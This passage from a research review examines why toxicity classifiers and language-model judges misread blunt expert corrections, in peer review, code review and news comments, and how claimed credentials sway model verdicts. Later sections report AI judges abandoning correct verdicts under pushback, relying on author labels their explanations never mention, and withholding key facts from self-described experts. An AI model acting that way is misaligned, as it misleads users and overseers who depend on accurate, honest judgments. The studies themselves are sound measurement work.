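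Haiku produced a false trend of about that size on the news comments. Replies further down a thread address someone more often. Among non-toxic comments, 23% of opening comments contain a second-person word, compared with 61% of replies six or more levels down. Toxicity fell by 0.12 points per level according to the crowd's labels but rose by 0.93 according to Haiku's. Rewriting the pronouns removed about two thirds of the distortion, while telling Haiku that direct address isn't toxic in itself made the distortion somewhat larger.

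Checking a labeler's overall agreement with people doesn't reveal this kind of error. When Yue asked Haiku for a rating from 0 to 100, its verdicts agreed with the crowd's better than Gemma's did. But Haiku's ratings still showed toxicity rising with depth, while Gemma's labels and the crowd's showed it falling. Yue proposes having people label a sample chosen to suit the comparison. For corrections, this would mean measuring false positives separately on corrections and on other comments. A random sample of comments might contain too few corrections to show a problem.

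### A rough calculation for corrections

Corrections are addressed to a particular person, so they may contain "you" more often than other comments. This is an inference, because Yue didn't identify which comments were corrections. The calculation below uses an illustrative mix in which 40% of corrections and 10% of other comments contain four or more "you"s, and the rest of both groups contain none. It assumes that every comment is acceptable by the crowd's standard and that Haiku's error rates are the same for corrections as for other comments with the same number of "you"s.

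| Labeler and its two error rates | Corrections flagged | Other comments flagged | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku (12% and 51%) | 27.6% | 15.9% | 11.7 points |
| Single crowd rater (6% and 10%) | 7.6% | 6.4% | 1.2 points |

Haiku's figure for corrections, for example, is 0.4 × 51% + 0.6 × 12%. With this mix, Haiku would wrongly flag corrections 1.7 times as often as other comments.

The mix probably overstates the problem, since four "you"s is a lot for a short correction. Removing the pronouns from such comments lowered Haiku's flag rate by 12 points rather than 39, so the pronouns themselves would account for only about 3.6 of the 11.7 points. The rest would come from whatever else those comments have in common.

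Many corrections don't address anyone. Of the six replies about antibiotics, only the insulting one contains "you", so a bias against the word wouldn't affect the score of the condescending one. An expert who begins with "You are wrong" risks a higher toxicity score than one who writes "Antibiotics do not cure influenza". Human readers may react similarly, since Wikipedia requests that open with "you" received low politeness ratings.

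### Repeating a false claim in order to refute it

A claim is hard to correct without repeating some of it. Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes "vaccines alter DNA" uses the claim, while someone who writes "the idea that vaccines alter DNA is wrong" only mentions it. A classifier that responds mainly to the words may flag both.

Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested this with pairs of texts, each containing a harmful statement and a reply that refuted it. The longest run of words shared by a statement and its reply averaged 3.4 words. Experts wrote the replies to hate speech. The replies to misinformation were a mix of real social media posts and texts by recruited participants.

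| Task | System | Refutations wrongly flagged | Harmful statements missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | Perspective (toxicity) | 20.0% | 36.7% |
| Hate speech | GPT-3.5 | 11.1% | 22.2% |
| Hate speech | GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% |
| Misinformation | GPT-3.5 | 22.1% | 13.9% |
| Misinformation | GPT-4 | 10.2% | 8.0% |

The hate-speech figures are uncertain by roughly 5 to 9 points either way. A specialized fake-news classifier did far worse than anything in the table, flagging 95% of the misinformation but also 98% of the refutations.

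GPT-4's mistakes seem to come partly from confusing the mention of harmful language with its use. Gligorić and colleagues separately asked it whether each text used or mentioned the harmful language. It wrongly flagged 15.8% of the refutations where it answered that question incorrectly, and 4.5% of those where it answered correctly.

A forceful tone may make a correction less likely to be misclassified as misinformation. The refutations that GPT-4 misclassified this way more often contained words like "vaccine", "gene" and "please", while those it classified correctly more often contained "fake", "lies" and "misleading". Gligorić and colleagues conclude that models make fewer mistakes when the disagreement isn't subtle.

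But they compared different replies, not edited versions of the same reply. "News" is also one of the words typical of the correctly handled refutations, so many of these may have been complaints about the media, and topic could explain part of the difference. *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity* (2025) looks for topic effects in the same archive of news comments that Yue used. It collects short, harmless comments that language models label toxic, then prompts a model to describe the likely speaker and situation behind each one, to see which topics recur.

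Gligorić and colleagues taught GPT-4 the distinction between use and mention by giving it definitions of both, a statement that mentioning harmful language doesn't make a text harmful, some worked examples, and an instruction to reason step by step. Wrongly flagged refutations fell from 8.9% to 1.6% for hate speech and from 10.2% to 4.2% for misinformation. The detection rate for harmful content also fell slightly, from 80.0% to 77.6% for hate speech and from 92.0% to 89.6% for misinformation. People could disguise harmful claims as refutations to get them past a classifier with these instructions.

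GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 are now several generations old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on current models. *DART* (2026) reports a similar problem in training language models to recognize differences between groups where they matter. It examines answers whose hate-detector scores rose sharply after the training. The detector flagged 68% of these answers, up from 28% before training, although a measure of appropriateness improved from 61% to 91%. After another model rewrote the answers, the detector still flagged 46%.

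According to *DART*, this happens because a correct answer has to name the group or the harmful claim it rejects. The set consists of failures, so the percentages don't show how common the problem is, but they do suggest that careful rewriting can't always prevent it.

### Perspective's errors on television news

Perspective had related problems years earlier. Hede, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *From Toxicity in Online Comments to Incivility in American News*, tested it on transcripts of three American programs from February 2019: PBS NewsHour, The Rachel Maddow Show on MSNBC, and Hannity on Fox News. Two people rated each of 219 excerpts on scales such as polite to rude. On average, they rated PBS the most civil, followed by MSNBC and then Fox, but Perspective scored PBS as slightly less civil than MSNBC. Its scores correlated with the human ratings at 0.51 for excerpts and 0.29 for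 whole transcripts.

Part of the trouble was that Perspective failed to detect sarcasm. It scored several mocking MSNBC excerpts between 0.10 and 0.15, though the raters gave them at least 7.5 on a scale where 10 is the most uncivil. It might also have given low scores to a condescending expert who avoided crude words. PBS programs often reported other people's offensive language or included guests who spoke bluntly about their own experiences, and Perspective tended to score these passages too high.

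To find the words responsible, Hede and colleagues put each of 2,671 words from the programs into five neutral sentences, such as "We wrote WORD on the page." They listed 325 inoffensive words that noticeably raised the average score but left every sentence below 0.5. The list predates Yue's experiment by five years and includes "you", "your" and "yourself".

The list also includes "fake", "lie", "lies" and "lying", which were typical of the refutations that GPT-4 handled correctly. Calling a claim a lie may therefore make a correction easier for a misinformation detector to recognize, but also raise the correction's toxicity score. But the effect of a single word was small. A word made the list if its average score was about 0.02 above the usual 0.09, and comment sections typically act only on scores of 0.8 or higher. A correction would probably need many such words, or something stronger,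 for its Perspective score to have any consequence.

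## Tests on peer review and code review

Most of the experiments on wording used comments from the general public. Peer review and code review are closer to expert correction, because the reviewer's job is to find mistakes. In peer review, researchers assess a paper before a conference or journal accepts it. In code review, programmers assess a proposed change before it becomes part of a program. A classifier that mislabels expert criticism as abuse should do so often in these reviews.

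### A benchmark of peer-review sentences

Luo, Peterson and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection*, built a test set from reviews on OpenReview, a website that publishes reviews from many computer-science conferences. Undergraduates picked out sentences that might be toxic, and senior researchers judged them. The final set has 313 sentences, 131 toxic and 182 acceptable, and leaves out those on which the judges still disagreed after discussion.

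A sentence counted as toxic if it fell into any of four categories: emotive comments, lack of constructive feedback, personal attacks, or excessive negativity. Lack of constructive feedback was the most common category, and only five sentences were personal attacks.

Perspective gave these sentences an average toxicity score of 0.03 and never more than 0.32. Even a threshold of 0.4, which some earlier studies used, would flag none of them. This would avoid false positives but miss "I find this assumption absurd." Lowering the threshold helps only a little. With the best threshold, which was below 0.06, Perspective's agreement with the judges was about 0.25 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

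Researchers still apply general toxicity classifiers to peer review. *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (2026) uses one trained on ParaDetox, a crowdsourced dataset for making text less toxic. The accuracy figures it cites appear to come from tests on ParaDetox, not on reviews. It also splits long reviews into overlapping pieces and keeps the highest score, so longer reviews have more chances to count as toxic.

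### How often GPT-4 flagged acceptable criticism

Luo and colleagues also gave GPT-4 a one-line instruction to judge whether each sentence was toxic. They report that its judgments agreed poorly with people's (a kappa of 0.06), but they don't report how many acceptable sentences it flagged. The reconstruction below derives that number from their published precision (67.71%), recall (46.33%), F1 (35.06%) and accuracy (46.33%).

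Recall and accuracy are identical for every model they tested. This happens when recall is an average over the toxic and acceptable sentences, weighted by how many there are of each, so precision and F1 are presumably averages of the same kind. An accuracy of 46.33% means that GPT-4 judged 145 of the 313 sentences correctly. If 17 of those were acceptable sentences, the other 128 were toxic ones. GPT-4 then missed 3 toxic sentences and wrongly flagged 165 acceptable ones. Of its 293 "toxic" verdicts, 128 were right, and of its 20 "not toxic" verdicts, 17 were right, so the average precision is:

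(131 × 128/293 + 182 × 17/20) / 313 = 67.7%

These counts are the only way to divide the 145 correct verdicts that gives the published precision, and they also reproduce the F1 and the kappa. By these counts, GPT-4 flagged 91% of the acceptable sentences. Only 44% of its flags were right, barely better than the 42% it would have got by flagging every sentence.

The same method works for the other two instructions that Luo and colleagues tried, which were a paragraph summarizing the four categories and a detailed definition of each category.

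| Model and instructions | Acceptable sentences flagged (of 182) | Toxic sentences caught (of 131) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one line | 177 (97%) | 131 (100%) |
| GPT-3.5, summary | 168 (92%) | 129 (98%) |
| GPT-3.5, detailed | 93 (51%) | 107 (82%) |
| GPT-4, one line | 165 (91%) | 128 (98%) |
| GPT-4, summary | 94 (52%) | 118 (90%) |
| GPT-4, detailed | 38 (21%) | 101 (77%) |

Detailed instructions removed most of GPT-4's false positives, though it still flagged one acceptable sentence in five. The instructions also gave it an advantage because they included the definitions the judges had used. Qwen-7B, a small open-weight model, flagged less readily. By the same reconstruction, it wrongly flagged 42 acceptable sentences with the one-line instruction, but it caught only 50 toxic ones.

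Nobody appears to have repeated this test on newer models either, so the 91% may be out of date. The sample may also be unusual, because the undergraduates started by looking for toxic sentences, and some of the 182 acceptable ones may have been borderline. Others were plainly neutral, such as a remark about how an algorithm samples its random features.

### Assertive or toxic

The judges had trouble separating an assertive tone from emotive language. They settled on a deletion test, under which a word is assertive, not toxic, if removing it weakens the criticism. The test doesn't protect anything on their list of emotive expressions, which includes "obviously", "just", rhetorical questions and exclamation marks.

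One reviewer wrote that "the authors lack any clear discussion" of their work's relevance. Removing "any" weakens the complaint, so the word is assertive. Another asked whether a better method would "not just be to take this brain information directly". The question means the same without "just", and the word is on the list, so it counts as emotive.

Luo and colleagues also print four sentences on which two judges never agreed. The last column of the table shows the result of the deletion test for each sentence.

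| Reviewer's words | One judge's objection | Result of the deletion test |
|---|---|---|
| "in fact, figure 3 does not say it all" | Sarcastic | "In fact" can go without loss, but the rest repeats the authors' own phrase to show which claim is wrong |
| "While the selected baseline is important, it is not sufficient." | Gives no explanation | Doesn't apply, because the objection is to a missing reason |
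| "Why do you ignore your original problem and methods, and consider this problem?" | Emotive question | Deleting "ignore" breaks the sentence, though "leave" would make the same point with less blame |
| "in its current state I don't believe this is appropriate" | Emotive wording, in "I don't believe" | Without "I believe", the verdict is firmer: "this is not appropriate" |

The test does not settle any of these disputes cleanly. It works for single words that add force, like "any", but works badly for sarcasm and blame, which usually depend on the whole sentence. It also works badly for hedges, because removing "I believe" strengthens the criticism, so the test does not protect a reviewer who softens a verdict this way.

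In the replies about antibiotics, "full stop" would probably pass because the correction is slightly weaker without it. "As most of us learned at school" would fail because the list includes appeals to what everyone knows.

### What the benchmark counts as toxic

"As any expert knows" is on the list of toxic phrases for the same reason. It can belittle an author who didn't know, but a reviewer can also use it to tell an editor that the point is uncontroversial, and deleting it would lose that information.

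The category for unconstructive feedback is even further from the usual meaning of toxicity. One of its examples is "The analysis is shallow." In another, a reviewer wrote that a feature "is not necessary" because the model, an LSTM, could learn the same pattern without it. This confident correction gives a reason, but the judges considered the reason unsupported and concluded that such criticism is unconstructive. The plain reply about antibiotics might fail by that standard too, since it explains itself but cites no evidence. The judges also rated each sentence on its own, although a reviewer may well give the evidence in the next sentence.

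A system can treat vague criticism as a fault in a review without calling it toxic. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (2025) describes an assistant for reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The assistant used Claude Sonnet 3.5 to prompt reviewers to make vague comments more specific, and treated unprofessional remarks as a separate problem.

These objections don't excuse GPT-4's performance with the one-line instruction. A narrower definition would move sentences like "The analysis is shallow" from the toxic group to the acceptable one. GPT-4 flagged all but three sentences in the toxic group, so its false positives would increase.

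### Rewrites that change the criticism

A site could offer to rephrase a harsh review instead of blocking it. Luo and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to make 35 toxic sentences friendlier while keeping the original critique. People preferred 28 of the rewrites.

One of the failures reversed the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer had called a paper's novelty "incremental", which in peer review usually means the advance is too small. GPT-3.5 kept the word but added "which is a positive aspect of the study". An editor who saw only the rewrite would count the point in the paper's favor.

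Some rewrites that people preferred also weakened the criticism. Definitions that were "wrong and confusing" became ones that "could benefit from clarification and correction", and an "absurd" assumption became one the reviewer respectfully disagreed with. The evaluation mainly tested whether a rewrite was less toxic, so the 80% success rate doesn't measure how often rewrites kept the criticism at full strength.

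Automatic scores can hide the same problem. *ToxiShield* (Anindya, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) presents a browser extension that flags toxic code-review comments and suggests replacements. Its rewriting model scored 95% for removing toxicity, 97% for fluency and 67% for preserving content. The content score measures the overall similarity of the two texts, not the share of facts kept. Deleting an insult lowers it, while a rewrite that reverses the verdict but keeps nearly every word could still score well. The combined score of 84% is the harmonic mean of all three, so high scores for removing toxicity and fluency partly offset lost content.

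### Why general classifiers struggled with code review

General toxicity classifiers can mislabel ordinary programming terms as aggressive, such as "kill" for ending a process or "dump" for copying out memory. Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2020), in *A Benchmark Study of the Contemporary Toxicity Detectors on Software Engineering Interactions*, tested five classifiers on code reviews and on programmers' chat messages. Performance fell on both, but more on the code reviews, which are more formal.

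In *Automated Identification of Toxic Code Reviews Using ToxiCR*, Sarker, Turzo and colleagues (2023) labeled 19,651 code-review comments and used them to train a classifier, ToxiCR. Their definition of toxicity covers insults, threats, personal attacks, flirtation, sexual references and swearing, but not bluntness or condescension as such. With these concrete rules, two raters reached a kappa of 0.92, far above the agreement on condescension among readers of the Globe and Mail comments.

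The table gives error rates from this test and from ToxiShield's. The two tests use different definitions and samples, so only figures from the same test are comparable.

| Test | Classifier | Acceptable comments flagged | Toxic comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiCR's | Perspective, above 0.5 | 21% | 30% |
| ToxiCR's | STRUDEL, as released | 24% | 23% |
| ToxiCR's | STRUDEL, retrained | 4% | 14% |
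| ToxiCR's | ToxiCR | 2% | 13% |
| ToxiShield's | ToxiCR, as released | 11% | 13% |
| ToxiShield's | GPT-4o | 1% | 52% |
| ToxiShield's | ToxiShield's own filter | 1% | 4% |

STRUDEL, an earlier tool for programmers, combines Perspective's score with the Stanford politeness classifier's score and a count of words. Retraining it on labeled code reviews cut its false positives from 24% to 4%, so most of the improvement seems to come from suitable labels. ToxiCR can also remove programming keywords and split variable names before it scores a comment, but these steps made no significant difference to its best model.

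Perspective's error rate in everyday use is far lower than the 21% found in this sample. Toxic comments are rare in code review, so Sarker and colleagues filled the sample with comments that Perspective had scored highly. Of about 2.1 million comments from the OpenStack project, only 4,118 scored above 0.5. Even if all of those had been acceptable, Perspective would have wrongly flagged about one comment in 500.

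ToxiCR still produces both false positives and false negatives. Programming terms caused 40% of its false positives, including one on a correction that began "you probably wanted 'die' here", where "die" is a command. Misread everyday phrases such as "get rid of" caused another 45%. But ToxiCR missed a condescending expert correction that raters had labeled toxic, in which a reviewer complained of "uneducated programmers calling any kind of polymorphism overloading" and asked for the right term.

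Civility classifiers for programmers have a broader target. Ferreira, Rafiq and Cheng (2022), in *Incivility Detection in Open Source Code Review and Issue Discussions*, define incivility as an unnecessarily disrespectful tone toward the forum, its participants or its topics. They trained classifiers on emails about rejected changes to Linux and on discussions that moderators had locked as "too heated" on GitHub, the main website for sharing and discussing code. BERT did well, with an F1 of about 0.9, when the training and test data came from the same source.

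However, the classifiers trained on the Linux emails recognized only 29% to 56% of the civil sentences from GitHub and labeled the rest uncivil. All of these sentences expressed some mood or style, because the researchers had set purely technical comments aside. The civil styles include "commanding", which a reviewer giving direct instructions might well use. BERT misclassified 22% of commanding sentences even in the Linux emails it was trained for, and an older method misclassified 89%. Both percentages are multiples of one ninth, so there may have been as few as nine such sentences.

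### Harsh words about code

Sarker, Turzo and Bosu (2025), in *The Landscape of Toxicity*, ran ToxiCR on 101.5 million GitHub comments, and it flagged 0.74% of them. Raters checked 600 of the flagged comments and confirmed 532 as toxic. At that rate, about 86,000 of all the flags would be false positives, fewer than one for every thousand comments. ToxiCR's 11% in ToxiShield's test is hard to reconcile with this result and probably reflects how that sample was drawn.

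The raters also added a category called object-directed toxicity, for anger, frustration or profanity aimed at software. One example calls a game graphic "beyond horrid" and offers to make a better one. If an expert says this about someone's work, the comment counts as toxic under this category even if it doesn't mention the person.

ToxiShield's labels include this category, but its annotators treated "this thing is still just terrible, average of 9s" as valid technical criticism. The filter flagged that comment, which counts as one of its 23 false positives in the test. It is hard to see why "beyond horrid" should be toxic if "just terrible" is acceptable, so some of the filter's errors may come from debatable labels. About a quarter of the false positives came from jargon, such as "anal" as an abbreviation of "analysis". A short companion paper by the same team, *Real-Time Toxicity Filtering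 for Open-Source Code Reviews* (2026), describes a reviewer who objected to a variable name because it implied disgust. The rewriting model treated the objection as toxic because the suggested new name contained "disgusting".

It is unclear whether condescension counts as toxic in ToxiShield's data. Annotators were supposed to count it only if the comment also fitted a category such as insult or arrogance. Yet the published examples include "Please try to understand the code you're commenting on", described as condescension and "implicit toxicity". A retrained version of ToxiCR scored that comment below 0.28, under its usual threshold of 0.5 for flagging.

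### Language models on GitHub conversations

In ToxiShield's test, GPT-4o flagged about 1% of acceptable comments and missed 52% of toxic ones, the opposite of GPT-4's error on peer reviews. Few of the acceptable comments were likely to be hard cases, because they were meant to be a random selection and the researchers had removed any that contained explicit profanity. The result therefore doesn't show that newer models tolerate blunt experts better.

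*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) reports the same pattern for a newer model, Nemotron-3-Super, tested on 898 conversations collected for *Understanding and Predicting Derailment in Toxic Conversations on GitHub*. The model correctly classified all 696 non-toxic conversations but missed 101 of the 202 toxic ones. The non-toxic conversations were again easy to classify, because the group excluded any that moderators had locked as too heated.

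Those conversations also allow a rough comparison by expertise. Project contributors, who usually know the code better than outsiders, wrote 42.5% of the first toxic comments and 47% of all comments in the toxic conversations, so they were no more likely than outsiders to turn toxic first. *Understanding and Predicting Derailment* calls their share of first toxic comments disproportionate, but it compares that share with the 24% of toxic conversations that contributors started. Quoting appeared in 27% of comments in the toxic conversations and 12% elsewhere. A model that learned to treat quoting as a warning sign would penalize people who quote a mistake to correct it.

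Models have particular trouble with arrogance, the ToxiShield category closest to condescension. Anindya and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet sort 1,200 comments into eleven kinds of toxicity and a non-toxic group. It wrongly called six comments arrogant, and five of those were not toxic. It also missed both comments that people had labeled arrogant. These numbers are tiny, but they give no reason to trust a model's judgment that a programmer sounds arrogant.

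Rahman and colleagues used a small model, Ministral, to label conversations, and told it that harsh technical criticism can be non-toxic if it stays professional. "Beyond horrid" might pass under that definition. Even the best cutoff on Ministral's own confidence caught only 14% of its errors. A second model, trained to predict which labels were wrong from Ministral's scores for eight features of each conversation, caught 69%. The most useful features were rising tension, subtle criticism and harsh language about code or process, while hostility toward people mattered little. Ministral's mistakes were therefore concentrated in tense technical disagreements, where people are likely to correct each other bluntly without abuse.

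## How classifiers and language-model judges respond to credentials

Commenters on a news site have to state their own credentials, as in "I am an infectious-disease physician." Such a credential can appear in the text that software scores, in a complaint from someone who disputes the software's verdict, or in a label on one of two answers the software is comparing. Researchers seem to have tested only the complaint on toxicity verdicts. For the other two, the evidence comes from related tasks, mostly judgments of truth or quality.

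### Credentials in the text itself

No published study seems to have measured how adding a profession or title to a comment changes its toxicity or politeness score. Such a test would need three versions of the reply about antibiotics: one without a credential, one with the physician's credential, and one that begins "I am an accountant". The third would show whether any change came from the claim to authority or just from an extra sentence about the speaker.

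A study of real comments would be harder because people rarely state credentials. In *Annotating Social Acts*, Bender, Morgan and colleagues (2011) searched discussions between Wikipedia editors for authority claims, which are statements meant to bolster the writer's credibility. They sorted these claims by what the writer relies on.

| Basis of the claim | Example | Share of 3,361 turns |
|---|---|---|
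| Outside source | Citing the Hague Convention on declarations of war | 13.7% |
| Forum rules | Asking whether sources meet Wikipedia's standards | 7.7% |
| Own experience | Describing the only place the writer has witnessed something | 2.3% |
| What people think or expect | "in the minds of most people" | 0.6% |
| Credentials | "a native born Midwesterner who is also a professional writer" | 0.1% |
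| Position in an organization | None found | 0% |

The credentials row represents only three turns. Wikipedia may be an extreme case, since its editors expect each other to cite sources, but a random sample of comments from elsewhere could also contain too few credentials to study. The labels are imperfect too. Annotators agreed moderately on authority claims overall (a kappa of 0.59) and very little on appeals to what people think (0.13). Those appeals would probably include "As most of us learned at school".

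In their study of authority claims, Bender and colleagues found that editors who cited an outside source drew an average of 0.49 expressions of disagreement in the next ten turns, compared with 0.20 for editors who cited forum rules. Expressions of agreement were about equally common (0.26 and 0.22). Disagreement here includes doubt, dismissal and insults, but they didn't measure toxicity. The citations may not have caused the disagreement, since people may cite sources mainly when a dispute is already under way.

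Most classifiers can't use a credential that appears outside the comment. All seven older classifiers that Yue tested take only the comment's text as input, so a profile that identifies the writer as a physician doesn't affect the score. The politeness classifier that Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues built didn't use the writer's status either, so when Wikipedia editors' scores rose after they lost an election for administrator, the rise came from changes in their writing.

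Human readers do care who is speaking. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), people decided whether to flag tweets containing slurs. The most important feature in a model of their decisions was whether they assumed the author belonged to the group the slur targets, though for some slurs this mattered less than whether the tweet seemed derogatory. Profession might have a similar effect, so that the same brisk sentence sounds informative from a physician and condescending from a stranger, but this study varied only group identity.

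Telling a language model who wrote a text can also change how it rates the text. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, had four models rate their agreement with 4,800 statements. Attributing the statements to Chinese authors lowered all four models' agreement ratings. An LLM labeler that saw the author's profession might therefore label a comment differently, but the nationality result doesn't show in which direction.

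The closest test of a credential within the text measures whether models accept a claim as true. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* announces a study by Omar, Sorin and colleagues that gave 20 models false medical claims, some backed by a fallacious argument. The models accepted 32% of the claims overall, according to DHInsights, and 34.6% of those endorsed by an expert, according to Medical Brief. The difference is small, but most other fallacies made the models less likely to accept a claim. An appeal to popularity lowered acceptance by almost 20 percentage points on average, as heise's *Medical False Statements* reports. Acceptance rose to 47% when the false claim appeared in a hospital discharge note. The notes' authoritative tone may explain some of this, but they were also real documents with one invented recommendation, while another part of the test used common health myths from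 Reddit, which are more likely to have been debunked in the models' training data. Because every claim was false, the study can't show whether an endorsement also helps a true claim.

### Credentials in a dispute over the verdict

An expert whose correction is flagged might appeal and mention a credential. *Jagged Judges* (2026), from Meta, tests a similar situation. Nine language models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged 100 texts from ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups. The researchers picked texts that were hard to classify, then argued against every verdict, right or wrong, for ten turns. The table shows how many yes-or-no verdicts had changed by the end, both for this task and for a second one in which the models judged whether answers to political questions were hedged.

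| Challenge | Toxicity verdicts changed | Hedging verdicts changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mild doubt | 18.8% | 11.9% |
| An argument | 14.4% | 30.1% |
| A claimed expert's disagreement, with an argument | 16.7% | 39.1% |
| Claimed consensus of three reviewers, with arguments | 25.1% | 54.0% |

On toxicity, the claimed expert had slightly less effect than mild doubt. Comparing the expert with an argument alone best isolates the credential's effect, because both challenges drew on the same stock of arguments. The expert added 2.3 percentage points on toxicity, or about 20 of 900 verdicts, and 9 points on hedging. On a five-point toxicity scale, the expert had slightly less effect than the argument alone (10.0% against 11.7%). Models may defer more on hedging because it is a matter of degree, with no correct answer.

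The choice of hard texts inflates these rates. For a third task, judging whether a chatbot's answer was safe, the researchers also drew an ordinary random sample. In that sample, the claimed expert changed 12.4% of verdicts and the argument alone changed 12.6%, so the credential added nothing. Differences between models were much larger. Averaged over all types of challenge, Grok-4.1 kept 57% of its yes-or-no toxicity verdicts and its reasoning version kept 92%.

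The credential didn't consistently make the judges stricter or more lenient. Of the yes-or-no toxicity verdicts that changed after the expert's challenge, 57% went from "not toxic" to "toxic", compared with 56% after the argument alone. On the five-point scale, only 27% of the changes were toward "toxic".

The changes made the judges less accurate. Across the five datasets with known answers, 56% to 63% of changed verdicts moved away from the right one, depending on the challenge, except when a persuader model adapted its arguments, which raised the figure to 70%. The judges may still have abandoned correct verdicts no more readily than mistaken ones, because a judge that starts out right 70% of the time and gives up right and wrong verdicts at the same rate will make 70% of its changes in the wrong direction. But the loss of accuracy means that an appeal to such a judge would be a poor remedy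 for a wrongly flagged expert, since people with bad arguments could use it too. *Jagged Judges* points out that most judges today give a single verdict and probably never receive a reply, so the problem would arise mainly if sites automated their appeals.

### Credentials on competing answers

Language models are often used to pick the better of two answers, and credentials have a clearer effect on that task. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models 100 pairs of Reddit answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. A line after each pair described the supposed authors. The researchers then swapped the descriptions and measured how much more often a model picked the first text when it had the more favorable description.

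For factual answers, GPT-4o's choices shifted by 18 percentage points when one answer was labeled as coming from "a human expert in the field" and the other from an unknown source. Labeling the author only as human shifted them by 7 points. GPT-4o never mentioned the expert label in its explanations. Dates had a larger effect, shifting its choices by 30 points toward answers labeled as written in 2025 over those labeled 1950. The author's supposed gender made no consistent difference to the judges' choices.

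Describing one author as educated and the other as uneducated shifted choices between stories by 8 points for GPT-4o, 65 for Claude 3 Haiku and 74 for Qwen3. The experiment always paired the two labels, so the shift could reflect a penalty for "uneducated" as much as a reward for "educated". Education appeared in 76% of Qwen3's explanations for factual answers but only 13% of those for stories, despite the labels' large effect there. Checking the judge's fairness by reading its explanations would therefore miss most of the bias.

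Marioriyad and colleagues regard any reliance on these labels as a flaw. This is easy to accept for stories, because a degree is weak evidence that a particular story is good. Reliance on labels is less clearly a flaw for factual questions, because an expert's answer is more likely to be right than a stranger's, and a judge that can't check the facts could reasonably give credentials some weight. The labels in the experiment were invented, but the judge could not have detected this.

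Whether such deference improves accuracy depends on how often the expert is right. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, gave 11 models exam questions in mathematics, law and medicine, each with a line stating which answer a person of a given rank favored. A small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54.3% of one set of medical questions correctly without an endorsement. A board-certified physician's endorsement raised its accuracy by 38.1 points when the physician was right and lowered it by 35.6 points when the physician was wrong. A first-year student's wrong endorsement lowered accuracy by only 1.9 points. The physician's wrong endorsements also made the model more confident in its answers.

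If the physician is right with probability q, and is equally likely to err on any question, the model's accuracy becomes:

54.3 + 38.1 × q − 35.6 × (1 − q)

An endorsement from someone who claims a credential improves the model's accuracy on average if that person is right more than about 48% of the time. With a physician who is right 90% of the time, the model reaches 85% accuracy, which is far better than it does alone but below the 90% it would get by copying the physician. The danger comes from people who choose their credential to suit a false claim, because they can be wrong almost every time.

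The effect may extend to people who only write like experts. Mammen and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on the same correct answers written in a professor's style and in a high-school student's style, with no titles attached. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity, the model became less susceptible to endorsements that carried titles. This suggests that models process an expert's style and an expert's title in related ways.

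*Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) found that adding a citation, real or fabricated, raised error rates in seven models, while the prestige of the journal or court hardly mattered. The largest increases, 3 to 22 points, came when a fabricated citation accompanied a true claim. Simple deference can't easily explain this, because a model that deferred to the citation would have correctly accepted the claim. An expert who is right may therefore be more likely to be judged wrong with a bad reference than with no reference.

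### Users who say they are experts

Users also tell chatbots their credentials, with mixed results. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) finds that a model's internal measure of expertise rises more when the user names a profession relevant to the question than an unrelated one. In *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), however, users described themselves as beginners, intermediate or advanced, and this had no effect on how readily the models adopted their opinions. Internally, the models barely distinguished the three levels. A named profession may be a stronger cue than a self-assessment. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) cites several other studies in which certainty or implied authority made models more inclined to agree with users.

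Stating a credential can also work against a person. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), an audit of advice on quitting smoking, found that five of six models gave self-described experts fewer of the key facts than they gave novices. It suggests that the models may have left out the basics to avoid sounding condescending. If so, the models withheld correct information because of how it might sound, without any classifier blocking it.

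### Whether credentials should earn leniency

Someone might argue that a site should tolerate a sharper tone from a physician correcting a medical falsehood than from other commenters. The physician is more likely to be right, so deleting the comment would probably harm readers more. Knowing a commenter's profession is also useful to readers, and treating its mention as a sign of arrogance would discourage people from disclosing it.

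But credentialed people also spread false information. *Perceived experts are prevalent and influential within an antivaccine community on Twitter* (Harris, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2024) examined widely shared accounts that posted about COVID-19 vaccines in April 2021. "Perceived experts", whose profiles suggested that they were medical professionals or biomedical scientists, made up 9.8% of individual users in the antivaccine community (185 accounts) and 17.2% in the provaccine community (386 accounts).

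By these figures, about 32% of the perceived experts in the two communities were on the antivaccine side, compared with roughly 48% of everyone else. Perceived experts were therefore more likely to be provaccine, but a credential didn't reliably indicate which side an account was on. The 32% isn't an estimate of how many doctors oppose vaccines, because the sample covers only accounts that attracted many retweets, and doctors with unusual opinions may attract more.

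Within the antivaccine community, credentials were almost useless for judging the quality of a user's sources. Thirty percent of perceived experts and 31% of other users had shared at least one link to a site that often fails fact checks. Perceived experts there also linked to academic research more often than others did, so a classifier that rewarded scholarly references would have favored them too. In both communities, perceived experts got more likes and retweets than comparable users, and the size of this advantage did not differ significantly between the two. A site that relaxed its limits on rudeness for everyone with a medical credential would have relaxed them for some of the most influential antivaccine accounts.

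The added harm would be limited, though, because toxicity classifiers already let polite misinformation through. Leniency would make a difference only for credentialed people who are both wrong and rude enough to be flagged. Settling the argument would require comparing the number of such people with the number of credentialed people who are right and equally rude, but Harris and colleagues didn't score tone.

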